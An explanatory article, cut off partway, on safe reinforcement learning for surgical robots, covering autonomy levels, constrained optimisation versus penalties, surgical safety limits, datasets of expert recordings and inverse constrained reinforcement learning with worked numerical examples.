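# Safe reinforcement learning for surgical robots: learning safety limits from surgeons' data and planning within them

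## What does it mean for a surgical robot to act safely, and why is that hard to learn?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error while staying within limits on the harm it may do. Surgery is one of the harder fields to apply it to. A robot that moves instruments inside a patient must stay clear of blood vessels, pull on tissue without tearing it and keep to many other limits. Surgeons apply many of these limits by trained judgement, and no manual gives them as numbers. Researchers therefore try to learn the limits from recordings of expert surgeons and build robots that plan and move within them. With the robots hospitals use today, a surgeon controls nearly every movement.

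### Who moves the instruments

Keyhole (minimally invasive) surgery uses several short incisions instead of one long one. The surgical team places a port, a narrow tube, in each incision and passes a camera called an endoscope and long, thin instruments through the ports. In robot-assisted keyhole surgery, the surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table, views a three-dimensional picture from the endoscope and moves hand controls. A bedside cart carries three or four hinged arms that hold the camera and instruments and follow the surgeon's hands. *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a guidance page from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, also lists a separate cart for supporting equipment such as the light source and the electrosurgical unit, which cuts and seals tissue with electric current.

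Software between the surgeon's hand and the instrument scales down hand movements, filters out tremor and, on recent machines, returns some sense of force to the surgeon's fingers (*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, 2026). The most established of these machines is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive, which counted 12,094 of them installed at the end of September 2026 (Intuitive, 2026).

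The da Vinci carries out a surgeon's decisions and makes none of its own. The FDA page calls such a device "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. The surgeon also stays in control when operating remotely. WSVN's *66-year-old man undergoes groundbreaking remote robotic surgery near Orlando* (2026) describes a surgeon in Florida who removed a patient's prostate from 35 miles away, controlling the instruments throughout, and reports the operation as the first of its kind in the United States.

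Medical roboticists adapted a scale from self-driving cars to describe what lies between this and a robot acting alone. Its six levels run from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). The levels are easier to tell apart by asking who or what performs each of four functions, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* takes from an international standard: generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result.

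- At level 1, robot assistance, the surgeon does all four and the robot passes the movement on. The da Vinci belongs here.
- At level 2, task autonomy, the surgeon decides and the robot executes one preprogrammed action. With the AquaBeam system, the surgeon completes a treatment map of the prostate and a robotically controlled waterjet then removes the tissue.
- At level 3, conditional autonomy, the robot also generates the plan for the individual patient. TSolution One designs the bone cuts for a knee or hip replacement and mills the bone while the surgeon watches.
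- At level 4, high autonomy, a robot would carry out a procedure with minimal human intervention.
- At level 5 it would need no surgeon.

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) rated 42 of the 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Machine learning had little part in moving any instrument. Only two robots' FDA filings reported using it, and there it helped to align the robot's coordinates with the patient's body, steer the camera and take measurements.

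The boundaries between levels are imprecise. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling at level 4 and Lee and colleagues place it at level 3, although both describe a surgeon who approves a plan and then supervises. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* lists suturing among the abilities of cleared level-3 systems, but none of the three such systems in the FDA review sutures. For safety, the four functions are more informative than the level number because they show which decisions a human no longer makes.

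A robot can also share one movement with a surgeon. In haptic shared control, the subject of *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026), the surgeon's force and the robot's force add up on the same instrument. The robot chooses its force at every instant rather than following a fixed program, so it has to learn which forces to choose.

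### States, actions, rewards and limits

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an instrument tip moves in a flat plane from (0,0) to (40,0), with distances in millimetres. An artery lies halfway along, with its centre at (20,0). The tip must never come within 8 mm of that centre, a radius that covers the vessel and a margin around it.

The state describes the situation at one moment, here the position of the tip. The action is what the robot does next, such as a move of up to 1 mm in any direction. The reward is a number that scores each step, here minus one point for every millimetre travelled until the tip arrives. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns the state into the next action, and in practice it is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve a policy by running it, recording the rewards, and adjusting the network so that actions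 which led to more reward become more likely. The algorithm repeats this many thousands of times.

A research system has the same parts, with only a little more detail. Zhang and colleagues gave their policy a state of six numbers: the instrument's deviation from a reference path, its velocity in three directions, its distance to the nearest obstacle surface and its progress towards the goal. The action was a force of at most 0.04 newtons along each axis. Their simulator could supply the exact distance to the obstacle, but in a patient, software would have to estimate it from camera images despite blood, smoke and moving tissue.

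With travel as the only thing that counts, the best policy in the artery example is a straight line of 40 mm, which runs through the middle of the artery. The standard way to forbid this is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the set-up above, with the added assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second score, the cost c, which records harm and which the algorithm keeps apart from the reward r:

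$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here s and a are the state and action at time step t, and 𝔼 is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, which vary because of slips, noise and differences between patients. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most d. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit.

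For the artery, a natural cost is 1 for each time step that the tip spends within 8 mm of the centre and 0 otherwise. A straight run through the artery spends about 16 steps inside this forbidden circle. If a policy goes safely round the artery 199 times and straight through it once, its average cost per run is about 16/200, or 0.08. With d set at 0.1 and no discount, this policy satisfies the constraint even though it severs the artery in one of the 200 patients.

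What a surgeon means by "stay off the artery" is a condition on every moment of every run:

$$\lVert p_t-(20,0)\rVert \ge 8\ \text{mm}\quad\text{for all } t$$

where p is the position of the tip. The two kinds of limit do connect. Because the cost counts steps inside the circle, the share of runs with any entry at all can be no larger than the average count, so d = 0.1 guarantees that at most one run in ten touches the forbidden zone. At d = 0 the average limit and the limit at every moment coincide, since a count that is never negative can average zero only if it is practically always zero. Discounting weakens the guarantee: with γ = 0.99, an entry at step 300 counts for about a twentieth of an entry at the start.

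The choice of cost matters as much as the limit. Suppose an engineer instead required the tip to be at least 8 mm from the artery's centre on average. The straight line through the artery, at constant speed, has an average distance of 10 mm, so it meets this requirement.

Some harms are best measured by a running total. Heat from an electrosurgical tip builds up in tissue, and blood loss accumulates too, so it makes sense to limit the total of each over the whole operation, as long as the limit applies to each patient separately and an easy case cannot offset a hard one. With a cut vessel, however, the outcome depends on the worst instant. One of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested reflects this by replacing the sum over time with a maximum. A neural network estimates roughly the worst value that a safety signal will reach during the rest of the run, and training pushes that value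 below zero. The estimate is still an average over possible runs, so it can be below zero even when a rare run would go badly.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

Many engineers skip the second score and instead subtract points from the reward whenever something harmful happens. This is simple and works with any standard algorithm, but it changes the meaning of the rule, because a policy that maximises reward will cause harm whenever the reward gained exceeds the penalty.

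In the artery example, the best policy depends on the size of the penalty for entering the circle. The shortest path that respects the 8 mm radius runs straight to the edge of the circle, follows the edge and leaves it on another straight line. It measures 43.2 mm, 3.2 mm more than the direct route. With a penalty of three points, the best policy cuts through the artery, and with a penalty of ten, it goes round. If the next patient has a larger vessel with a keep-out radius of 15 mm, the detour grows to 11.9 mm, and the best policy cuts through the vessel even with a penalty of ten.

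A large enough penalty would prevent entry if control were perfect, but real instruments slip, so the expected penalty depends on the probability of entry. Suppose entry loses 100 points and each millimetre of path loses one. Going round at 9 mm instead of 8 mm lengthens the path by 0.9 mm, so a reward-maximising policy will take the extra millimetre of margin only if it lowers the chance of entry by more than 0.9 percentage points. The engineer who set the penalty at 100 never knowingly chose that threshold. If the penalty is raised to thousands of points, the policy may learn to keep still because it loses so much at every early mistake.

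Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation, on a task where an instrument had to leave its path, avoid a rigid obstacle and rejoin the path. The better of their two penalty-trained methods generally earned the most reward and followed the path most closely. The method with an explicit constraint moved more cautiously, spent less time near the obstacle and had no collisions when they changed the obstacle's shape. They tested only one abstract task with no tissue, and they do not claim that their constrained method beats a separate safety check on each movement.

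Training is still hard with an explicit constraint. The usual technique, the Lagrangian method, automatically adjusts the size of the penalty until the average cost falls to d. Zhang and colleagues point out that this method can become numerically unstable as d approaches zero, which is the limit a surgeon would choose for cut arteries.

### What surgeons have to keep to

The artery is an example of one kind of surgical limit. The table lists the main kinds and separates the part an engineer can write as a formula from the part that still needs a surgeon's judgement.

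| Kind of limit | Example | What an engineer can write down | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-go zone | The dissector stays off an artery | Distance from tip to vessel at least r | Where the vessel lies today, and how large r should be |
| Fixed entry point | The shaft pivots where it passes through the abdominal wall | Distance from shaft to port close to zero | Very little |
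| Force and tissue tension | The grasper lifts the gallbladder without tearing it | Force at most F | The right F for this tissue, in this patient |
| Instrument in view | A hot tip stays inside the camera picture | Image position of the tip within the frame | Whether the picture is clear enough to go on |
| Order of steps | The surgeon clips a duct before cutting it | No cut until a condition holds | Whether the condition really holds |

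The fixed entry point is the easiest to write down. The port allows an instrument to tilt in two directions, to spin and to slide in and out, and a sideways push at that point would strain the abdominal wall. Roboticists call the pivot the remote centre of motion. If the port is at c and the shaft passes through a point q in the direction of the unit vector u, the limit reads

$$\lVert (c-q)-\big((c-q)\cdot u\big)\,u\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

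The left side is the distance between the port and the line of the shaft, and ε is a small tolerance. The robot can compute this distance from its joint angles once the team has marked the port. Commercial machines already do something similar. Lee and colleagues list the Senhance robot, which uses a digital pivot point to reduce the twisting force at the incision, and a prostate biopsy robot that sends several needles through one channel around a virtual pivot.

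The order of steps can also become a hard rule when the steps have clear names. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ArthroCut*, adapted a large vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to give a knee-surgery robot commands to move, align and cut. A filter on the model's output blocks the cut command until the saw is validly aligned. In seven bench trials on a knee prosthesis, the system averaged an 86% success rate over the six standard cuts. The filter controls only the order of the commands, not the accuracy of the cut. It also depends on a numerical test of alignment, which optical trackers fixed to bone can provide, but there is no such test for whether a duct is clear enough of fat to clip.

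No-go zones are also easier to set for bone than for soft tissue. Robots for knee, hip and spine surgery hold the instrument within virtual boundaries that the surgical team takes from a scan, which works because bone keeps its shape after the scan. But a gallbladder moves when someone lifts it. Researchers have trained networks on video of gallbladder removals to mark safe and dangerous areas for dissection. In a viewpoint published with *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University calls for patient-specific models that keep robots inside protective boundaries. Such a model would locate the vessel, but someone would still have to decide how far from it the robot should stay. Surgeons vary that margin with bleeding, inflammation, the tool in hand and how well they can see.

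Tension is the most tacit of all, because surgeons apply it reliably but cannot state how much is right. A surgeon has to pull tissue taut enough to show the layer where it will part cleanly, and judges the pull from how the tissue stretches and changes colour. Any fixed force would be too weak for a healthy gallbladder or too strong for an inflamed one. A cap on the robot's motor force prevents gross accidents but gives little guidance on good traction.

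Keeping the instrument in view lies somewhere in between. One line of code can check whether the tip is within the frame, but a tip inside the frame can still be hidden behind a fold of bowel. Automated camera control, which Senhance offers, addresses the problem by moving the endoscope instead of the instrument.

### Why the robot cannot find the limits by trying

A reinforcement learning algorithm has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict and learning from what happens. Its policy starts out close to random. In the artery example, the cost is zero everywhere outside the 8 mm circle, so a policy that has never entered the circle has no information about where the edge is. It has to cross the edge many times, from many directions, before the network learns the whole boundary accurately.

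A simulated artery resets after every run, but on a patient each of those crossings is an injury. Arteries lie in different places in different patients, so what the robot learned from one injury would not fully apply to the next patient. Some harm also appears too late for the robot to learn from it. A burn to the bowel wall, for example, can open days after the operation, with no signal during surgery to mark the movement that caused it.

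Researchers therefore do the trial and error elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues trained the robot's policy entirely in simulation and stopped updating it before two people steered against it through a force-feedback device, with the instrument and the obstacle still simulated. Others teach a policy to copy demonstrations, which are recordings of experts doing the task. Such policies have already operated on pig tissue outside the body. In either case, the tacit limits have to come from demonstrations, because a simulator penalizes only the violations its programmers anticipated.

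Now suppose the robot doesn't know the 8 mm limit. It has only the artery's position and recordings of ten surgeons who each moved an instrument from (0,0) to (40,0). All ten paths go around the artery, and none comes closer than 11 mm to its centre. If the surgeons kept to a circular limit, its radius is at most 11 mm. Any smaller radius fits the recordings equally well, including the true 8 mm and also 3 mm, which would let the robot pass dangerously close to the artery. The ring between 8 and 11 mm is safe, but no surgeon entered it. A robot that treats the ring as forbidden needs a path of at least 46.2 mm, which is 3 mm longer than the shortest safe path.

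## What do recordings of expert surgeons show about safety, and what do they miss?

The ten recordings in the artery example contained only the position of an instrument tip, but real recordings contain more. A surgical robot can log the position, orientation and speed of each instrument tip and the angle of its jaws many times a second. Researchers save this motion log with the endoscope video, and many teams add labels. A phase label names the step of the operation, such as clipping a duct, and a gesture label names one movement, such as pushing a needle through tissue. Other labels outline the instruments and organs in the video.

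Each kind of data helps set different safety limits. Motion logs give speeds and the distance between the shaft and its entry point, video shows where a vessel lies, and phase labels give the order of steps. Only a force sensor measures tension directly, and few datasets include force readings.

### The main collections

For more than a decade, the standard dataset was JIGSAWS, the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set, which has about three hours of da Vinci recordings (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, *Open-H-Embodiment*, 2026). According to *Deep Neural Networks for the Assessment of Surgical Skills* (2021), it shows eight people stitching synthetic tissue, tying knots and passing a needle through metal hoops. Only two of them had more than 100 hours of experience with the robot, and four had less than ten.

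Later datasets used animal tissue. The *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2024) contains mock gallbladder removals. For *ImitateCholec*, Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal on 34 pig specimens outside the body. They used the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the da Vinci robot, and divided the phase into 17 tasks.

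Open-H is far larger. Nelson and colleagues pooled 780 hours of data in 119 datasets from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. Of these hours, 499 come from patients, 119 from bench models, 84 from simulators, 75 from animal and other tissue outside the body, and 3 from live subjects outside routine clinical recording. CMR Surgical, a British manufacturer, contributed 489 of the 499 patient hours, all from its Versius robot. The data on living human tissue are therefore less varied than the list of 20 robots suggests.

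Other collections contain video but no data on instrument motion. Cholec80, which *Extended KAFR* describes, has 80 gallbladder removals by 13 surgeons at one hospital in Strasbourg, with seven labelled phases. *Video Dataset for Surgical Phase, Keypoint, and Instrument* (2025) has video from three medical centres. PhysioNet, an online archive of medical research data, hosts Endoscapes2023, which has 201 gallbladder removals with annotated anatomy.

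| Collection | Contents | Size | Setting | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIGSAWS | Motion, video, gesture labels, skill scores | 103 trials, about 3 hours | Bench model | Public |
| Expanded CRCD | Motion, video | 80 recordings, about 7 hours | Tissue outside the body | Part of it is in Open-H |
| SutureBot | Motion, video | 1,890 recordings, about 6 hours | Silicone pad | Part of it is in Open-H |
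| ImitateCholec | Motion, several camera views, task labels | Over 18,000 recordings, about 20 hours | Pig tissue outside the body | Public |
| Open-H | Motion, video, some labels | 125,815 recordings, 780 hours | Simulators to patients | Open licence (CC BY 4.0) |
| Cholec80 | Video, phase labels | 80 operations | Patients | Public |
| Endoscapes2023 | Video, annotated frames | 201 operations | Patients | Restricted |

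### Recording without a robot

Video alone is a poor substitute for the motion log. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) located an instrument's shaft from its edges in the endoscope picture with a median error of 10.7 mm, which is larger than the 8 mm keep-out radius in the artery example. Most keyhole operations also have no robot to log the motion. Yee and colleagues cite a sample of US hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019 in which surgeons did three of every four minimally invasive abdominal operations with hand-held instruments.

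Yee and colleagues therefore built a logger that fits on the shaft of an ordinary instrument, outside the patient. Because the port leaves a rigid instrument only four ways to move, four numbers and the opening of the jaws describe it completely. A motion sensor measures the tilt and spin. A small range finder points down the shaft and measures the distance r from the logger to the port. If the tip is a known length ℓ from the logger, the depth of the tip inside the body is

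$$d=\ell-r$$

A magnetic sensor on the handle measures the jaw opening, and a separate channel logs the foot pedal that switches on the electrosurgical current. The version for live surgery runs on a battery and sends its data by radio.

To check the logger, the team attached an instrument carrying it to a robot arm that could measure the true position of the tip. After calibration, the typical error in depth was 1.36 mm, and the errors in spin and downward tilt were under half a degree. On the first version, the depth reading arrived 349 milliseconds late and the angle readings only about 25 milliseconds late. An instrument moving at 50 mm per second travels 16 mm in the difference, so the log would combine the angle from one place with the depth from another. The team measured each sensor's delay and shifted its readings back to correct for it, which halved the depth error.

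The logger's compass heading drifts in an operating room, so the team relied on it only for movement within 1.6-second stretches. A policy can learn how to move from this relative motion. But the log does not show where the tip was in relation to an artery, so a learner that needs this distance to identify no-go zones still has to estimate it from the video.

The method makes recordings easier to collect because it needs no robot in the operating room, although the team needed one to calibrate the sensors. In a single session, a surgeon performed appendix removals on four live rabbits, yielding 849 usable recordings that total 135 minutes. The team also made 533 recordings on two rabbit cadavers and released both sets. Training a policy on the cadaver set first reduced its prediction error when only a quarter of the live recordings were used. With all the live recordings, it made almost no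 difference, and the policy passed the same acceptance tests either way. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue needs demonstrations on live tissue, though their evidence comes from one operation and four animals.

Even the recordings from live animals include rehearsals. To get many attempts from each rabbit, the surgeon practised the cut by pressing the pedal with the current off, and divided the appendix with current only once per animal. At most four of the 849 recordings can therefore show living tissue reacting to a cut made with current. The logger also has no force sensor, so the data don't directly record the pull that a surgeon would feel through a hand-held instrument.

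### Almost every recording is a success

Surgeons try not to injure patients, so recordings of their work contain few injuries. This gives a learner examples of only the safe class. A network that labelled every state as safe, including the centre of the artery, would make no mistakes on the ten artery recordings.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that Open-H consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Its inventory lists two datasets of failures, neither of them from patients. One holds about ten minutes of simulated gallbladder surgery, and the other holds 299 attempts to pull back tissue on a bench model.

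Unlabelled errors cause the opposite problem. In hundreds of hours of real surgery, some instruments slip and some vessels bleed. A learner that treats every recorded state as permitted will include those moments unless someone has marked them.

Technical errors are common in training exercises. For *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments*, Hutchinson, Li and colleagues (2021) had two or three annotators review each gesture in part of the JIGSAWS dataset. The annotators found at least one error in 46% of the suturing gestures and 31% of the needle-passing gestures. Most of the errors were repeated attempts or instruments leaving the camera view. The exercises used synthetic tissue, which could not be injured.

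In one gesture, pulling the suture through with the left hand, an instrument left the camera's view 120 times in 163 examples. *What Can Spatiotemporal Characteristics of Movements in RAMIS Tell Us?* (2017) notes that the rules of the exercise forbade participants to move the camera, so the exercise itself may have caused many of these exits. In a patient, the surgeon would have moved the endoscope. A learner could still reasonably infer from the recordings that surgeons don't care about keeping instruments in view.

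### What the surgeon knew

A surgeon may steer a dissector around a fold of fat near the gallbladder because there is an artery behind it, because the other instrument is in the way, because a different angle might be better, or because the view is blocked. The recorded path looks the same in every case. If the surgeon was avoiding an artery but the learning algorithm marks the upper left of the image as forbidden, the robot will avoid empty space in the next patient and may steer into the artery, which now lies somewhere else.

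The recording equipment can cause detours too. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, collected 600 demonstrations on a soft model while software limited speed and workspace. These limits were a sensible way to protect the hardware, but they could lead a method that infers limits from such data to treat the engineers' workspace boundary as a surgical one.

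Surgeons act partly on information that recordings don't contain. Nelson and colleagues point out that, in a real operation, the next action depends not only on the current endoscope picture but also on what happened earlier, the patient's history and the surgeon's preferences. For example, in some patients the artery to the right half of the liver runs unusually close to the gallbladder's duct. A surgeon who has seen this on a preoperative scan might keep 12 mm away from the area, but come within 5 mm when the anatomy is ordinary (both numbers are invented). If the two patients look alike through the endoscope, a model trained on their pooled recordings would apply the 5 mm distance to both, because the recordings show surgeons safely passing at that distance.

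Video also misses what the surgeon feels. A surgeon who feels a hard stone inside a duct will place the clip elsewhere, but the video shows only a clip in a slightly odd position. Nelson and colleagues report force readings for only one Open-H dataset, which covers ultrasound scanning and includes no cutting or pulling of tissue. Tissue that stretches gives some visual evidence of tension, but scarred tissue may hardly stretch before it tears.

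Five Open-H datasets from the University of British Columbia include recordings of the operator's gaze, taken 120 times a second. If a surgeon glanced at a fold just before making a detour, the glance would be a useful clue to the reason, but it would not show whether the surgeon saw an artery there or only suspected one.

### Different surgeons, different patients

If five surgeons pass above the artery in the example and five pass below it, their average path runs through the artery. A policy trained to minimise its average error can learn this path even though no surgeon took it. Diffusion policies, the type that Yee and colleagues trained, generate a whole short movement at a time and can keep that movement on one side. This avoids averaging the two routes, but it doesn't settle which margin to adopt when one surgeon stays 11 mm away and another stays 15 mm away.

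Taking the smaller distance assumes that what is safe for one operator is safe for another. Part of a surgeon's margin allows for slips, and a robot makes different errors. Nelson and colleagues found that instruments on their test robot wore during the evaluation, which changed how the cables moved the tips. A robot whose real tip position has drifted by 3 mm can't safely copy a steady-handed expert's closest approach.

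Variation in technique can also look like error. Hutchinson and colleagues compared the order of gestures in each JIGSAWS trial with a standard sequence and marked the departures. They caution that some departures reflect a surgeon's style. A learner that treated the standard sequence as a safety rule would therefore forbid some acceptable techniques.

A dataset with many recordings can come from only a few patients or animals. The 18,000 demonstrations in ImitateCholec come from 34 gallbladders, and the 849 rabbit recordings come from four animals. Having few patients matters most for rare anatomy. Suppose one patient in 200 has an artery in an unusual place. In a collection of 80 patients, the size of Cholec80, there is a 67% chance that none of them has it. With 201 patients, the size of Endoscapes2023, the chance is still 37%. A patient with that anatomy would then be out of distribution,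 meaning unlike the data the model learned from, and the robot could behave badly in ways that did not show up during training.

The habitual extra margin instead makes the safe set, the collection of states that the robot may enter, conservative, meaning that it leaves out states that are safe but that nobody has shown to be safe. Surgeons stay well away from an artery when the detour is easy, so no recording in the artery example comes closer than 11 mm. Another hundred recordings at 11 mm or more would not change the estimate. In a patient with little room around the vessel, the robot might find no permitted path, although a surgeon could pass at 9 mm without difficulty. An engineer who wants to reduce the margin cannot tell from the data whether 3 mm or 6 mm is a safe amount to remove.

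### Adding the missing examples

One remedy is to record how surgeons get out of trouble. Hansen and colleagues systematically recorded recovery manoeuvres as well as good executions, and the SutureBot data also includes recoveries. A recovery starts with the instrument in a bad position, for example with the clip applier beside the duct instead of around it, and shows the way back. This gives the learner examples of states that experts want to leave. But recoveries only cover errors that someone can undo, so there is no recovery recording for a bile duct that the surgeon has cut by mistake. Some errors that can be undone, such as a missed grasp on a pig specimen, may also be clumsy without being dangerous.

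Surgeons can also provide safety data by taking control from a running policy, as the surgeon in the rabbit trials could do at any moment. Each takeover shows that the surgeon found something unacceptable, but not which feature of the scene it was. A nervous surgeon will also take over early, so the data will again include the surgeon's habitual safety margin.

Surgeons can instead annotate dangers in recorded video. Endoscapes2023 supports assessment of the critical view of safety, the point in a gallbladder removal when the surgeon has cleared enough tissue to be sure which structures to clip. *Vision techniques for anatomical structures in laparoscopic surgery* describes the Dresden Surgical Anatomy Dataset, which has 13,195 images with labels for eight abdominal organs, the abdominal wall and two vascular structures. If a vessel is outlined, a learning algorithm has a plausible explanation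 for a surgeon's detour near it. But the outline doesn't show how close to the vessel is safe, and annotators can't feel the tissue from an image.

Annotation can also capture some of the judgement involved in traction. Voros's dataset *LapEx* (2025) contains 30 stomach operations by two surgeons, with the surgeon's exposure of the tissue labelled as good, satisfying or unsatisfying. These grades could help a robot recognise poor exposure, but they do not specify a maximum force. The LapEx paper also criticises the field for seldom measuring how much annotators vary. If two surgeons would draw a danger zone 4 mm apart, a dataset with one outline per picture does not show the disagreement.

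Labelling video by hand is slow, and automatic labels are not yet accurate enough to derive rules from. Nelson and colleagues labelled phases and gestures by hand in 500 minutes of gallbladder surgery, then trained a network to label all 80 hours. On held-out video, the network identified the phase correctly about 65% of the time and the gesture 56% of the time. In data labelled this way, many apparent exceptions to the rule that clipping comes before cutting would be labelling errors.

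Privacy and ownership limit which gaps can be filled. Nelson and colleagues list ethics review, patient privacy and proprietary robots among the obstacles to recording in hospitals. Attaching a patient's scan and history to each video would supply some of the hidden information, but it would also make the patient easier to identify. Su and colleagues built their own robot because commercial machines restrict access to low-level control. The licence for *GynSurg*, a collection of recorded gynaecological operations, bars commercial use, so a manufacturer could not train a product on it.

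The most direct way to make up for the lack of violations is to stage them on a simulator or a physical model. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, show that a method can infer a cost from a small set of undesirable recordings even when nobody has marked when each one went wrong. They name surgical robotics as a field where costs are hard to specify, but they tested the method only on simulated speed-limit and navigation tasks. Their undesirable recordings also break the limits by a large margin.

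In the artery example, a staged pass through the centre of the vessel would show only that the keep-out radius is greater than zero, which leaves every value up to 11 mm possible. A pass at 7 mm that a surgeon labels unsafe would narrow the range to between 7 and 11 mm, and a pass at 9 mm labelled safe would narrow it to between 7 and 9 mm. Passes just inside and just outside the limit are therefore much more informative than gross violations. But a pass at 7 mm on a model injures nothing, so the label depends on a surgeon's opinion of what would have happened in a patient, and another surgeon might call the same pass safe.

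## How can safety limits be inferred from what surgeons do?

If a surgeon who wants a short path takes a 46.2 mm route to a point 40 mm away, something must rule out the straight line, which would be 6.2 mm shorter. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning automates this reasoning. An engineer supplies a set of demonstrations and the task reward, such as minus one point per millimetre. The algorithm looks for options that would have earned the experts a higher reward and infers constraints that explain why nobody took them.

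The engineer has to supply the reward because recordings alone cannot determine both the reward and the constraints. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so most methods fix the reward and recover only the constraints. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) defend this approach in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing these other things" and that the first half is often easy to write down. An engineer can easily score whether a needle has reached the far side of a wound, but would struggle to list everything the surgeon avoids on the way.

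### Three routes and ten recordings

Surgeons don't optimise perfectly, so the algorithm needs a rule for how much their paths may vary. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the maximum entropy model, in which an expert picks each allowed path with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward:

$$P_C(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if } \tau \text{ avoids } C,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

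Here τ is a path, r(τ) is its total reward and C is the set of forbidden states and actions. Z(C) is the sum of the numerator over all allowed paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β describes how closely the expert follows the reward. At β = 0 the expert picks an allowed path at random, and at a very large β almost always picks the best one.

Suppose three routes lead to the same target, with rewards of −4 for the straight route, −5 for the middle one and −6 for the longest. An artery blocks the straight route, and the other two are harmless. The algorithm isn't given this information, but it has ten demonstrations, all of which take the middle route.

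With β = 1 and nothing forbidden, the model predicts that a surgeon takes the straight route 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the longest 9%. The chance that none of ten surgeons takes the straight route is then about 0.00002, so there is good reason to forbid it. With the straight route forbidden, the model predicts that 73% of surgeons take the middle route and 27% the longest. The chance that none of ten takes the longest is then about 0.04, so forbidding that route also makes the recordings more likely, even though it is safe.

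| Forbidden routes | Chance that one surgeon takes the middle route | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.0000008 |
| Straight | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Straight and longest | 1 | 1 |

More generally, the likelihood of N independent demonstrations is the product of their numerators divided by Z(C)^N. The numerators stay the same whatever the algorithm forbids, as long as it forbids none of the demonstrated paths. The likelihood is therefore highest when Z(C) is smallest, which happens when the algorithm forbids everything the experts did not do. In the artery example, it would forbid every point in the plane that none of the ten instrument tips touched.

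Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time. Each candidate forbids a single state, action or feature, such as entering a marked region. In each round, the algorithm picks the candidate that removes the most predicted probability without excluding any demonstration. This greedy choice can miss the best combination, but they prove that the constraints chosen in two rounds remove at least three quarters of the probability that the best pair would remove.

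The algorithm also needs a stopping rule. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted mix of paths is from the recorded mix. They stop when the next constraint would lower the divergence by no more than a threshold, set at 0.1 in their main experiments. In the example, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the number in the middle column of the table. Forbidding the straight route lowers it by 1.09, and then forbidding the longest route lowers it by another 0.31. A threshold of 0.1 would forbid both routes. A threshold of 0.5 would correctly forbid only the straight route, but nothing in the recordings shows that 0.5 is the right value.

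The rule uses the divergence because the raw probability of a dataset shrinks as the dataset grows, but this means the rule ignores how much evidence there is. A single recording of the middle route gives the same gain of 0.31 as a thousand recordings, although it would be far more surprising for a thousand surgeons to avoid a harmless route than for one to do so.

The result also depends on β, which sets how closely surgeons follow the reward. If they follow it three times as closely (β = 3), only 5% of them would take the longest route under the model once the straight one is forbidden. The chance that none of ten surgeons takes the longest route then rises to 0.61, the gain from forbidding that route falls to 0.05, and the algorithm stops correctly with a threshold of 0.1. The engineer therefore has to know how closely surgeons follow the reward before the algorithm can tell a forbidden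 route from an unpopular one.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations. The constraints it found were real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the agents were heading for the bottom right corner and would rarely have made that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the constraints it inferred did not exist.

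They also applied it to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of the squares it covered and wrongly marked three squares elsewhere. They had first obtained the reward by running inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, on recordings of people crossing the space without the obstacle. Surgical researchers could do the same by recording surgeons on a bench model with no artery and then recording the same surgeons on one with an artery. Any change in the paths would be due to the artery, although surgeons may also move differently when nothing can bleed.

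### A neural network as the constraint

Testing candidates one by one works on a grid of 81 squares, but a surgical robot's state contains many continuous numbers, so there are too many candidates to test. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of forbidden states with a neural network ζ, with adjustable weights θ, that gives each state-action pair a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A path's value is the product of the values along it, so one forbidden step rules out the whole path.

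Training repeats a loop:

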